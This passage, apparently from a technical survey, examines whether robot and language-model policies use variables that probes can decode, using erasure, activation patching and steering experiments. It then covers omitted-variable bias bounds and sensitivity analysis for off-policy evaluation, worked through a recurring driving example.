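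Erasure can also damage other variables encoded in similar directions. If the directions for pedestrians and crossings have a cosine similarity of 0.6, erasing the pedestrian direction shortens the crossing signal by 20%. A car that brakes only for crossings might then brake less, which would wrongly suggest that it had been using the pedestrian variable. Erasing a random direction controls for general damage but not for this overlap, so the evaluator should also test the car on empty crossings.

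The policy may still use a variable even if erasing it doesn't change the policy's behaviour. LEACE removes only linearly decodable information, and later layers can combine activations nonlinearly. In the Othello network that Nanda and colleagues probed, a piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. Linearly erasing the piece's colour could leave both facts intact, so the network could still compute the colour from them. The information may also reach the output through a path that bypasses the erased activations.

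### Copying activations from a matched input

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one variable, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian. The evaluator records a layer's activations on the first input, copies them into a run on the second, and lets that run finish. If M measures the output, such as the probability of braking, the effect of layer ℓ is

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=M\big(h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{pedestrian}}\big)-M\big(h_\ell^{\text{clear}}\big)$$

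If the car brakes on the clear road, the copied activations contain information that later layers use to decide whether to brake. Copying only some of the activations in each layer shows which ones affect braking.

Copying all the activations of a layer near the output proves much less, because they may already contain the finished action. Grant and colleagues recorded the robot policy pi-0.5 doing one task, then copied activations from two layers of the part that produces actions into runs on another task. The robot followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although it was looking at a different scene. On a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm still released its grip at the old position in all 50 trials. This shows that the copied activations specify positions, but it doesn't show what made the policy choose the task.

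Another of their experiments tests the instruction's effect more directly. They recorded activations from the part of pi-0.5 that processes images and language, and copied them into runs with an empty instruction. In the Goal part of LIBERO, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, this raised success from 6% to 80%, compared with 90% for the normal instruction. In the Spatial part, success rose only from 62% to 78%, which was not statistically significant. The instruction therefore affects pi-0.5's actions when the scene leaves the task open.

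Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that multiplies the difference in activations by the gradient of the output:

$$\text{estimate}(\ell)=\big(h_\ell^{\text{pedestrian}}-h_\ell^{\text{clear}}\big)\cdot\nabla_{h_\ell}M$$

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can misjudge larger ones. Suppose the probability of braking is σ(10s − 5), where s is 0 on a clear road and 1 with a pedestrian. Changing s from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.99, but the gradient at s = 0 gives an estimate of 0.07. Wulff compared such estimates with the real effects in the action-producing parts of two robot policies. They matched closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in pi-0.5, so a low estimate needs to be checked by actually copying the activations. In GR00T N1.7, reversing words such as "left" and "right"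 changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little but had some of the largest estimated effects on the action.

#### Another route to the action

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked connections inside pi-0.5 instead of copying activations. Their success rates show how a second route can mislead an evaluator:

| Blocked connection | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
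|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| From the instruction to the action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Between the instruction and the image | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

In Goal, the instruction reached the action through pi-0.5's activations for the image. Blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the action made no difference, but blocking the earlier exchange between the instruction and the image reduced success to 11.5%, about what a robot would achieve by always doing the same task out of the ten. An evaluator who blocked only the direct connection might wrongly conclude that pi-0.5 ignores the instruction.

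The Long column shows the opposite error. Blocking the exchange between instruction and image reduced success to zero, but also blocking the direct connection raised it to 71.5%. A lack of information can't explain the zero, since the policy did much better with even less. The first block probably gave the action-producing part activations that never occurred in training.

### Steering along a probe's direction

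An evaluator steers a network by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. If the policy uses that direction, the car should brake more as the push towards "pedestrian" grows and less when the push is reversed. A push of the same size in a random direction should have little effect. The change in braking should also appear at strengths that occur naturally, because a very large push can change the action even if the policy doesn't normally use the variable. If steering fails, the probe may have found a direction that predicts the variable but that later layers don't use.

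*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks probe accuracy and the response to steering through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. In one version of the experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2% during training, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61.0%. When the final model answered incorrectly, the probe still identified the right task 95.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the tasks in the prompt.

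In another experiment, the activations were steered away from the model's wrong answer and towards either the correct answer or the probe's answer. The control was a random shift of the same size.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired by steering to the correct answer | Repaired by steering to the probe's answer | Repaired by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
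| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, the smaller model already responded well to steering towards the correct answer. Steering towards the probe's answer is identical when the probe is correct, so the 61-point difference between the two means that the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the model's errors. The effect of steering towards the probe's answer depends on both the probe's accuracy and the network's response, and steering towards the correct answer helps separate them. Neither kind of steering shows that the unedited model uses the direction.

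Counting only the errors that steering corrects can also miss correct answers that it makes wrong. Over all prompts, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

### Language models that give the wrong answer

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model answers wrongly although its prompt contains the right answer. A typical prompt set KEY1 to "apple", added filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", added more filler and asked for KEY1. The researchers took the cases where Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong value from a list of about 50, and trained a linear probe to find the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right in 73.9% of these cases, compared with about 2% for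 guessing.

That was the best of four settings. With 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, which gave one key several values and asked for the first, its accuracy was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer. In most of the errors in these three settings, the probe didn't find the value either, so they may not be cases of encoded information going unused.

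Karim and colleagues then copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where misleading filler caused an error. Copying from late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. This suggests the fault is close to the output. They also tried repeating the key's value every 128 tokens, which raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. This is a useful remedy but weak evidence about the cause, because a fresh copy would help just as much if the model had lost the original value.

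#### Causal questions

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on 80 yes-or-no questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered correctly only 35 to 52.5% of the time. Linear probes trained on stories that agree with common sense found the answer the story supported at least 96.9% of the time.

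One test of whether Qwen2.5-7B uses this information measured how much its output probabilities changed when cause and effect were swapped in a question. Erasing the direction associated with the swap reduced this change by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. LEACE reduced it by only 21.6%. The direction therefore affects the output, but steering along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

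They also took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the final token's activations at a late layer with those from matched common-sense questions. The model then answered 57.1% correctly. This is weak evidence that the copied activations contained the right answer, because a yes-or-no answer unrelated to the question would be right about half the time.

Ding and Zhang also acknowledge a confound in the study's probe results. The label for causal direction partly correlates with the format of the question, so a probe could detect the format instead of the evidence in the story. They built a controlled set of questions to rule this out, and the probe on Qwen2.5-14B passed. But the model also answered all of those questions correctly, so the controlled set doesn't reproduce the gap between what the probe detects and what the model answers.

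Changing the answer format gives evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time on the ordinary yes-or-no question but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. Choosing the direction of an arrow may be an easier task, but the result suggests that a model can use a variable in one answer format and not in another.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes on models to read what kinds of outside help a request called for, such as a search or a change to a database. The probes were right on 92.5 to 94.8% of requests, but the models did substantially worse when they had to classify the same requests in words. Describing a task is different from acting on it, so a model that misclassifies a request might still call the right tool.

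### Whether the probe computed the answer

One objection to these studies is that the probe may compute the answer from information that the network never combined. In the study by Karim and colleagues, the same kind of probe was 1.9% accurate on the input layer, 8.3% on a middle layer and 73.9% on the last. It received the activations at only one position, so it couldn't search the prompt for the key. The network must have brought some information about the value to that position.

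The probe could still have done the final step. The last layer may contain both "apple" and "banana", with "banana" stronger. A probe trained only on errors could then learn to pick the weaker one. Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar when six models had to track a variable through Python programs. On the models' errors, the right value was their second choice 29 to 41% of the time, and the probe never did better than the models' own output scores.

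A probe that outperforms the model's answer therefore doesn't show that the information was lost before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal example. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activations contain Z exactly. The network computes the scores

$$S=(0,\;Z-2)$$

for the answers 0 and 1. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0. A probe on the activations is right on every error, but so is anyone who reads the second score. The information reached the scores, and the fault is in choosing the larger one.

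The matched control trains one decoder on the last activations and another of the same kind on the output scores. On 193 errors by the final Pythia-1.4B model, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. Their average losses were almost the same, so there was no sign that the scores had lost information. The test could have missed a difference because it was small, with only 20 training examples per answer.

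Steering needs a matched control too, such as steering towards a wrong answer. In 18 synthetic experiments this control did harm, as it should. On real Python code it also repaired some errors, so a successful repair there was not good evidence that the model had already encoded the right value.

### Probe accuracy across 32 models

If models use the information that probes find, we might expect models with higher probe accuracy to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

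Probe accuracy hardly predicted the models' scores. The best of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. Among 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words such as "himself" showed a significant relationship. That relationship may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted the scores on one grammatical task.

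The researchers also checked whether a probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb, in individual sentences from difficult parts of the benchmark. The probe's success or failure matched the model's on the same sentence pair only 40 to 60% of the time.

Despite these results, the models may use grammatical structure in a different form from the trees that the probes were trained to predict. A comparison of 32 models could also miss a modest relationship between probe accuracy and behavior. But an evaluator can't use probe accuracy to rank models by how well they will behave.

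### Instructions that robots encode and ignore

*Encoded but Not in Control* changed the instruction in LIBERO-Object to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. The paper applied linear probes to two of the policies, pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

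However, the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction. The word "milk" identifies the object, so a probe there could succeed even if no information about the milk reached the action. To look closer to the output, the researchers applied each policy's final action-producing step to its earlier layers. The predicted movements changed when the instruction named another visible object, so the wording had some effect on the action side. But the size of a change doesn't show whether the movement shifted towards the new object, so this doesn't establish that the object's identity could be decoded there.

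In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's movements. They applied a linear probe to the activations for each image patch that showed an object, to test whether the probe could tell if that object was the one named in the instruction. Its average accuracy was 51.5% in a policy that ignored instructions, where guessing gives 50%, and 77.5% in a version retrained on scenes with several possible instructions. The first policy had received the object's name but had barely connected it, at least in a linear form, to the object in the image. A variable that appears to be encoded but unused may therefore be partly unencoded.

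Ji and colleagues argue that a weak connection did exist and that a stronger signal for the scene's usual target overrode it. To isolate it, they compared two objects, A and B, under two instructions. Write x(i | j) for the activations at object i when the instruction names object j. The instruction signal is

$$I=\tfrac12\Big[\big(x(A\mid A)-x(B\mid A)\big)-\big(x(A\mid B)-x(B\mid B)\big)\Big]$$

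The appearance of the objects and any fixed preference for one of them cancel out. Adding 32 times this signal at the named object raised the success rate of one policy, OpenWAM, from 3.8% to 53.0% on LIBERO-CF tasks that required picking up an object other than the usual target. Moving the usual target's signal to the named object worked about as well, with 50.8% success.

The later layers can therefore use such a signal if it is strong enough. But the researchers chose where to add it, so their intervention supplied the right object's location. The experiment is like steering a language model towards an answer that the evaluator already knows.

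### How the diagnosis changes the repair

In the driving example, retraining only the layers after the representation could reduce the average loss to 0.1 if the representation contains information about the pedestrian and those layers can extract it. Without that information, retraining them can't bring the average loss below 1.

The training data must also include cases where using the variable improves the agent's performance. For a robot that ignores its instructions, these are cases where the instruction differs from the scene's usual task.

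None of these studies retrained only the output stage. The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who retrained whole policies with an extra objective. They paired recorded images with alternative instructions and trained the policies so that a linear probe could read from their activations which object the instruction named. This required labels for the objects but no new demonstrations. OpenWAM's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and it reached 49.6% in scenes that the extra labels didn't cover. Its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%.

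In one layer of OpenWAM, the instruction signal became about four times as long but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Training seems to have strengthened a signal that was already there. Another policy, LingBot-VA, improved only from 12.3% to 29.8%, so the method doesn't work equally well on every network.

An engineer who suspects that a variable is encoded but unused can freeze the representation, retrain the output stage on conflicting cases and test it on new ones. Success would show that the representation contained enough information to recover the variable, though a large output stage might have learned to compute the variable on its own, as a powerful probe can. If the policy still ignores the variable after training on many varied cases, the next step is to retrain the representation.

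## Bounding the harm from an omitted variable

Engineers often choose or retrain a policy using logs of past decisions and their results. If a log omits a variable that affected both, it can make a bad action look good. Suppose a human driver brakes in 90% of frames with a pedestrian and 10% of frames without one, and the log records the driver's action and the loss but not whether a pedestrian was present. As before, pedestrians are in 10% of frames, braking has a loss of 1, and driving on has a loss of 100 with a pedestrian and 0 without. Only 1.22% of the frames in which the driver drove on contain a pedestrian, so driving on has an average loss of 1.22 in the log, and braking appears to reduce the loss by 0.22 per frame. Driving on in every frame would actually have an average loss of 10, so braking in every frame reduces it by 9. If the driver had braked in 95% of frames with a pedestrian,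 driving on would have an average loss of only 0.61 in the log, and an engineer who trusted the log would choose a policy that never brakes.

The error, 8.78 in the first case, is omitted-variable bias. The log alone isn't enough to determine its size, but a sensitivity analysis calculates how far the conclusion could shift if the omitted variable had a given strength.

### The regression formula

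Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, start from a linear regression. An analyst wants the effect τ of a treatment D on an outcome Y, holding fixed some recorded variables X and one unrecorded variable Z:

$$Y=\tau D+X\beta+\gamma Z+\varepsilon$$

Without Z, the analyst can only fit the same regression with Z left out. The resulting estimate differs from τ by

$$\text{bias}=\gamma\,\delta$$

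Here γ is the difference in outcome between cases that differ by one unit of Z but have the same treatment and X. Similarly, δ is the difference in Z between cases that differ by one unit of treatment but have the same X. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the product γδ as the variable's "impact times its imbalance".

In a survey in Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes. Location could explain this difference if people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, people there would have to score about 0.39 higher for location to explain the whole result, which is a large difference for small and fairly uniform villages.

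This works for a variable with natural units, but nobody knows what one unit of "political attitudes" is. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in shares of variation:

$$|\text{bias}|=\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}\times\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y\text{ given }D,X)}{\mathrm{sd}(D\text{ given }X)}$$

R²_Y is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that Z explains once the treatment and X are known. R²_D is the share of the treatment's remaining variation that Z explains once X is known. The last fraction is the ratio of the outcome's residual standard deviation to the treatment's, which the analyst can calculate from the data.

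The robustness value condenses this into one number. It is the share of both kinds of remaining variation that an omitted variable would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

$$\mathrm{RV}=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\Big),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}}$$

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. With t = 10 and 10,000 degrees of freedom, f is 0.1 and the robustness value is 9.5%. With the same t and only 100 degrees of freedom, it is 61.8%. Both results are highly significant, but a much weaker omitted variable could explain away the first. More data makes an estimate more precise without making it any more robust to a missing variable.

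The calculation can be too pessimistic when everyone in a group receives the same treatment. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) reanalysed a study of whether people in counties exposed to rising seas are more supportive of climate measures. Everyone in a county has the same exposure, so a confounder can bias the estimate only through differences between counties, which account for about a third of the remaining variation in attitudes. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. The same reasoning should apply to a robot's log if the robot makes the decision under study, such as which route to take, once per episode and the analyst counts every frame as a separate case.

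### From regressions to representations

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the formula to models that need not be linear, including neural networks. Their version uses two functions. The outcome model g predicts the outcome from the treatment and whatever else is known. The balancing weight α says how much each logged case should count so that the weighted average of outcomes gives the effect. For a yes-or-no action D that the logged decision-maker takes with probability e, the weight is

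$$\alpha=\frac{D}{e}-\frac{1-D}{1-e}$$

A frame in which the driver drove on despite a pedestrian gets a large weight because the log contains few such frames.

Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, apply this theory to information that a neural network discards. One of their examples is an online listing for a cardigan. Its colour affects both price and demand, and an economist who replaces the photograph with a network's summary may lose the colour. If θ* is the effect calculated with full information and θ the effect calculated from the representation, then

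$$\theta^*-\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[(g^*-g)(\alpha^*-\alpha)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in the predicted outcome when the discarded information is restored, and the second is the change in the balancing weight. In the log of the driver who brakes for 90% of pedestrians, with returns as the outcome, the two brackets are:

| Logged frame | Share of frames | g* − g | α* − α | Contribution to bias |
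|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove on, pedestrian | 1% | −98.78 | −8.78 | 8.67 |
| Drove on, clear road | 81% | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Braked, pedestrian | 9% | 0 | −4.44 | 0 |
| Braked, clear road | 9% | 0 | 4.44 | 0 |

The contributions add up to the 8.78 found earlier. Nearly all of that total comes from the 1% of frames where the driver failed to brake for a pedestrian. The results in those frames were far worse than in the average frame where the driver drove on, and those frames should have counted for far more.

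If the representation preserves either the outcome prediction or the balancing weight, one of the brackets is zero and so is the bias, whatever else the representation discards. Training a representation only to predict outcomes reduces the first bracket but does not directly reduce the second. Earlier papers found the same product in narrower settings. Clivio, Feller and Holmes (2024), in *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference*, derived it for methods that reweight one population to resemble another. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) derived it for pay gaps between groups when a network summarises each person's job history.

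### Working out the bound

Someone who has only the representation can't calculate g* or α*. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore split the bias into four factors:

$$\theta^*-\theta=\rho\;C_Y\;C_D\;S$$

| Factor | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S | Square root of the unexplained variance of the outcome times the mean square of the weight α | Estimated from data |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of that unexplained variance that the discarded information would explain | Assumed |
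| C_D | √(r / (1 − r)), where r is the share of the mean square of α* that α misses | Assumed |
| ρ | How closely the two errors go together, from −1 to 1 | Assumed |

Suppose S is 2, and the analyst thinks the discarded information would explain at most 4% of the unexplained variation in the outcome and 10% of the full weight's mean square. Then C_Y is √0.04 = 0.2 and C_D is √(0.1/0.9) = 0.333. With the worst possible alignment, ρ = 1, the bias is at most

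$$1\times0.2\times0.333\times2=0.133$$

With an estimated effect of 0.5, the true effect could then be anywhere from 0.367 to 0.633, and an estimated effect of 0.1 could have the wrong sign.

The bound can be much larger than the bias. In the driving log, S is 25.9, C_Y is 1 and C_D is 0.8, so the bound is 20.7, more than twice the actual bias of 8.78. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which the treatment is the square of a hidden, normally distributed variable U, and U itself is added to the outcome. U explains all the remaining variation in both, yet omitting it causes no bias because U and its square are uncorrelated. An analyst who doesn't know how the omitted variable relates to the outcome can set ρ and C_Y to 1 and judge only C_D.

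### Calibration by deleting an input

The 4% and 10% above were arbitrary, and choosing these values is the hard part in practice. One approach is to delete an input the analyst has and measure how much worse the outcome model and the balancing weight become. The analyst can then ask whether the missing information could be as strong as the deleted input, or several times as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against a cruder version that compares a hidden variable with the ordinary regression statistics of an observed one, because omitting the hidden variable distorts those statistics too.

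Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tried this on 186,335 price changes for 7,725 clothing and shoe products on Amazon. They estimated that a 1% price rise lowers an index of demand, based on sales rank, by about 1.13%. They wanted to know whether demand was elastic, which on their scale means an effect stronger than −0.605. When they deleted the images and product attributes and kept only the text, the deleted information accounted for 0.17% of the unexplained variation in demand and 1.8% of the weight's mean square. Missing information would have to be 20.4 times as strong as the deleted information to overturn the conclusion that demand was elastic. The robustness value was 13.2%, meaning that the confidence bound reaches −0.605 when missing information accounts for 13.2% of both quantities and alignment is perfect.

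The multiple of 20.4 is less reassuring than it sounds because the deleted inputs mattered so little. It corresponds to about 3.5% of the unexplained variation in demand and 37% of the balancing weight's mean square. A hidden sales promotion might account for 3.5% of the variation, though 37% of the weight's mean square would be a lot. The benchmark also failed in two of the three versions of the analysis, where the model with text alone estimated the balancing weight better than the model with all the inputs. Deleting an input measures how well the networks learned to use it as well as how much information it contains.

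Assuming too strong an omitted variable can also worsen performance. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, trained text models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows. Performance on new data was best when the assumed product ρC_YC_D was about 0.8 for sentences rated for how positive they sound, and about 0.06 for hate speech. Above those values, the added caution made the models worse.

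### Applying the formula to an agent

The identity can apply to a learned agent, with the action as the treatment, the return as the outcome and the policy's activations as the representation. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Aradillas Fernández and colleagues write about economic data, not agents. Lin and colleagues come closest to this application, using a language model's loss on a task as the outcome and a numerical encoding of the text as the representation.

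The translation requires the full observation to include everything that affected both the logged action and the return. Otherwise, the identity covers only what the network lost between its input and its activations, and anything unobserved adds further bias. The log must also contain different actions in similar situations, because the balancing weight becomes infinite when an action never occurs. A deterministic policy therefore can't supply the log by itself. Because the return also depends on later actions, the analyst must specify which policy acts after the decision under study.

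#### The added-variable test

If somebody has measured a candidate variable V, perhaps with a second camera or by labelling frames by hand, there is no need to assume the first factor. An engineer can check whether V helps to predict the return once the activations R and the action a are known. One predictor receives R and a, and the other receives R, V and a. With the best possible predictors, the fall in squared error is

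$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-g(R,a))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(G-g(R,V,a))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(g(R,V,a)-g(R,a))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is the square of the outcome error in the identity, with V as the discarded information. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use this relation to tune and calibrate representations; using it to test a policy's activations is again an inference. The engineer fits both predictors on some drives and compares their errors on others. If adding V clearly reduces the error, V contains information about the return that the first predictor couldn't get from the activations. As with probes, a predictor that is too simple can create a false gap.

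In the log of the driver who brakes for 90% of pedestrians, adding the pedestrian as a predictor of return reduces the squared error from 98.8 to zero. If the log instead comes from an expert who brakes exactly when a pedestrian is present, every braking frame has a return of −1 and every other frame has a return of 0. The action alone then predicts the return perfectly, so adding the pedestrian can't reduce the error. A negative result is therefore uninformative unless the log includes frames in which the driver did the wrong thing.

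A positive result isn't enough either, since a variable such as rain can help to predict the return without changing the best action. The engineer must also estimate V's value of information from the larger predictor. For the decision-maker who knows only R, the engineer averages that predictor's outputs over the distribution of V given R. The estimate is sound if the activations and V together account for everything that influenced both the logged actions and the returns. Using the smaller predictor g(R, a) for that decision-maker would reintroduce the bias the engineer is trying to avoid. For the driver who brakes for 90% of pedestrians, g estimates the expected loss from driving on as 1.22 instead of 10.

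### Zero bias with the whole value lost

Omitted-variable bias is an error in an average effect, so it can be zero even when a policy misses everything it could have gained by treating different situations differently.

Suppose a test driver in the driving example decides whether to brake by tossing a coin. The probability of braking is ½ in both states, pedestrian and clear road, so the balancing weight is 2 or −2 with or without information about pedestrians. The second bracket of the identity is therefore zero, and so is the bias. The average saving from braking estimated from the log, 9 per frame, is correct. But an engineer who acts on this average will build a car that brakes in every frame, which loses 0.9 more per frame than a car that can tell the two states apart.

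| Logged driver | Omitted variable | Error in the estimated saving from braking | Value of knowing the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for 90% of pedestrians and in 10% of clear frames | Pedestrian | 8.78 | 0.9 |
| Brakes on a coin toss | Pedestrian | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brakes in 80% of rainy frames and 20% of dry ones | Rain | 1.2 | 0 |

In the last row, rain falls half the time and adds 2 to the loss whatever the driver does. The bias is substantial, but detecting the rain would not change the car's actions. So neither quantity can substitute for the other.

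This is a particular problem for an agent that gathers its own data. If it explores at random, the chance of each action depends only on its own representation. Omitting a variable from that representation then causes no bias in the average effects estimated from the log, even if the variable is the presence of a pedestrian. The added-variable test does detect the omitted pedestrian in a log of actions chosen by coin toss, because it uses only the outcome error and doesn't multiply it by an error in the weight.

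### Representations that lose confounders

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, distinguish two problems with networks that compress a patient's record before estimating how well a treatment would work for that patient. "Loss of heterogeneity" means that the effect for the patient differs from the average effect for everyone with the same representation. "Representation-induced confounding bias" means that the estimate of even that average is wrong, because the representation has lost something that affected both treatment and outcome. They treat the bias as the main problem because they consider an effect for a subgroup good enough for many medical and policy decisions. For someone looking for what a policy has missed, loss of heterogeneity is at least as important, and their bounds don't cover it.

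The bounds compare the odds of treatment given the full record x with the odds given its representation φ. If π is the probability of treatment, they assume

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))}{\pi(\varphi)/(1-\pi(\varphi))}\le\Gamma$$

for every record that has the representation φ. Most sensitivity analyses have to guess Γ because the confounder is hidden. Here the full record is available and only the representation has lost it, so Melnychuk and colleagues estimate Γ by training one network to predict the treatment from the record and another to predict it from the representation. In the driving log, the odds of braking are 9 with a pedestrian and 0.22 over all frames, so Γ is 41. For the coin-tossing driver it is 1. Given Γ and the spread of outcomes, they calculate the highest and lowest average effects consistent with the data.

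They then tested policies that treat when the whole range is above zero, don't treat when it is below zero, and otherwise leave the decision to someone else. On simulated data with a one-number representation, a basic network made the wrong decision 30.8% of the time. With the bounds, it was wrong on 17.9% of the decisions it still made. With a two-number representation, the error fell from 9.8% to 6.1%. The bounds helped in most of the other comparisons, but one method's error on an image-based benchmark rose from 16.0% to 35.3%. Since the error rates leave out the deferred cases, part of the improvement may come from avoiding the hardest ones.

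Γ also grows when the representation loses a variable that affected only the treatment, even though that loss does no harm. Γ depends on the single worst case too, and Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that in a simple model with a normally distributed confounder, the true Γ is infinite however weak the confounder is. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds*, Huang and Pimentel (2023) instead limit the share of variation in the weights that the omission can account for. This gave narrower and more stable ranges in their comparisons.

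### Hidden variables over many decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from one policy to estimate the reward a new policy would receive. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of doctors who chose treatments partly from clinical intuition that nobody recorded.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states that the logs can't determine the new policy's value if the hidden variable's influence is unlimited. The usual remedy is to assume the hidden variable changes the odds of each logged action by at most a factor Γ, and to report the range of values that remain possible. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and a larger Γ gives a wider range. The errors multiply across decisions, so if Γ is 1.5, the weight on a logged sequence can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 after one decision and up to 58 after ten.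 The 2020 paper concludes that with more than one decision, off-policy evaluation is "almost always unreliable" even under such a limit.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) assumes that the hidden variable is drawn anew at each step and gets tighter lower bounds by adding knowledge of how the environment works. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive the tightest possible bounds for tasks with no fixed end, but have to approximate them because the exact calculation is hard.

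Another approach avoids Γ and uses only the best and worst possible rewards. For a single decision, it uses the logged losses where the driver drove on and assumes that driving on could have led to any loss from 0 to 100 where the driver braked. In the log of the driver who brakes for 90% of pedestrians, the average loss from driving on in every frame would be at least 0.82 × 1.22 = 1 and at most 1 + 0.18 × 100 = 19. The true figure of 10 is inside this range, and an engineer who knows that braking has a loss of 1 would choose to brake. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends worst-case reasoning to sequences of decisions and trains a network to maximise the lower bound on its return. The resulting policy has a guaranteed minimum performance, but it may be needlessly cautious.

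The assumed strength of hidden confounding can change the recommendation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an application to sepsis treatment that limited this strength to a value between 1.4 and 2.5. Allowing for hidden confounding moved the recommended policy away from fluids and towards drugs that raise blood pressure, in line with earlier clinical meta-analyses. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a hidden variable of that strength exists.

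### Why a bound does not find the variable

All these ranges assume a strength for the hidden variable, and the log can't confirm that assumption because it is consistent with both a strong hidden variable and none at all. A wide range means that a variable of the assumed strength could overturn the conclusion. That is a good reason to collect more data or add a sensor before deploying the policy, but the range doesn't show what the sensor should measure. A narrow range means that a variable of that strength couldn't change the estimate of the policy's return much, though the policy may still be missing something valuable, as in the coin-toss log. Methods that measure strength instead of assuming it, such as the added-variable test and the bounds of Melnychuk and colleagues, need a record of the variable or of the full input that contains it.

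Lin and colleagues try to use the bound in reverse, to estimate how strong the omitted variables are. They used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems it had probably seen in training, to predict its results on altered versions of the problems. The prediction adjusted for every difference between the two sets that a given text representation captured. The predicted scores were too high, especially where the alterations changed the logic of a problem and not just its numbers. The researchers then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound reached the true score. The required strength was much greater for problems with changed logic. On those problems, it was smaller when GPT-4.1 itself supplied the representation than when older networks or word lists did.

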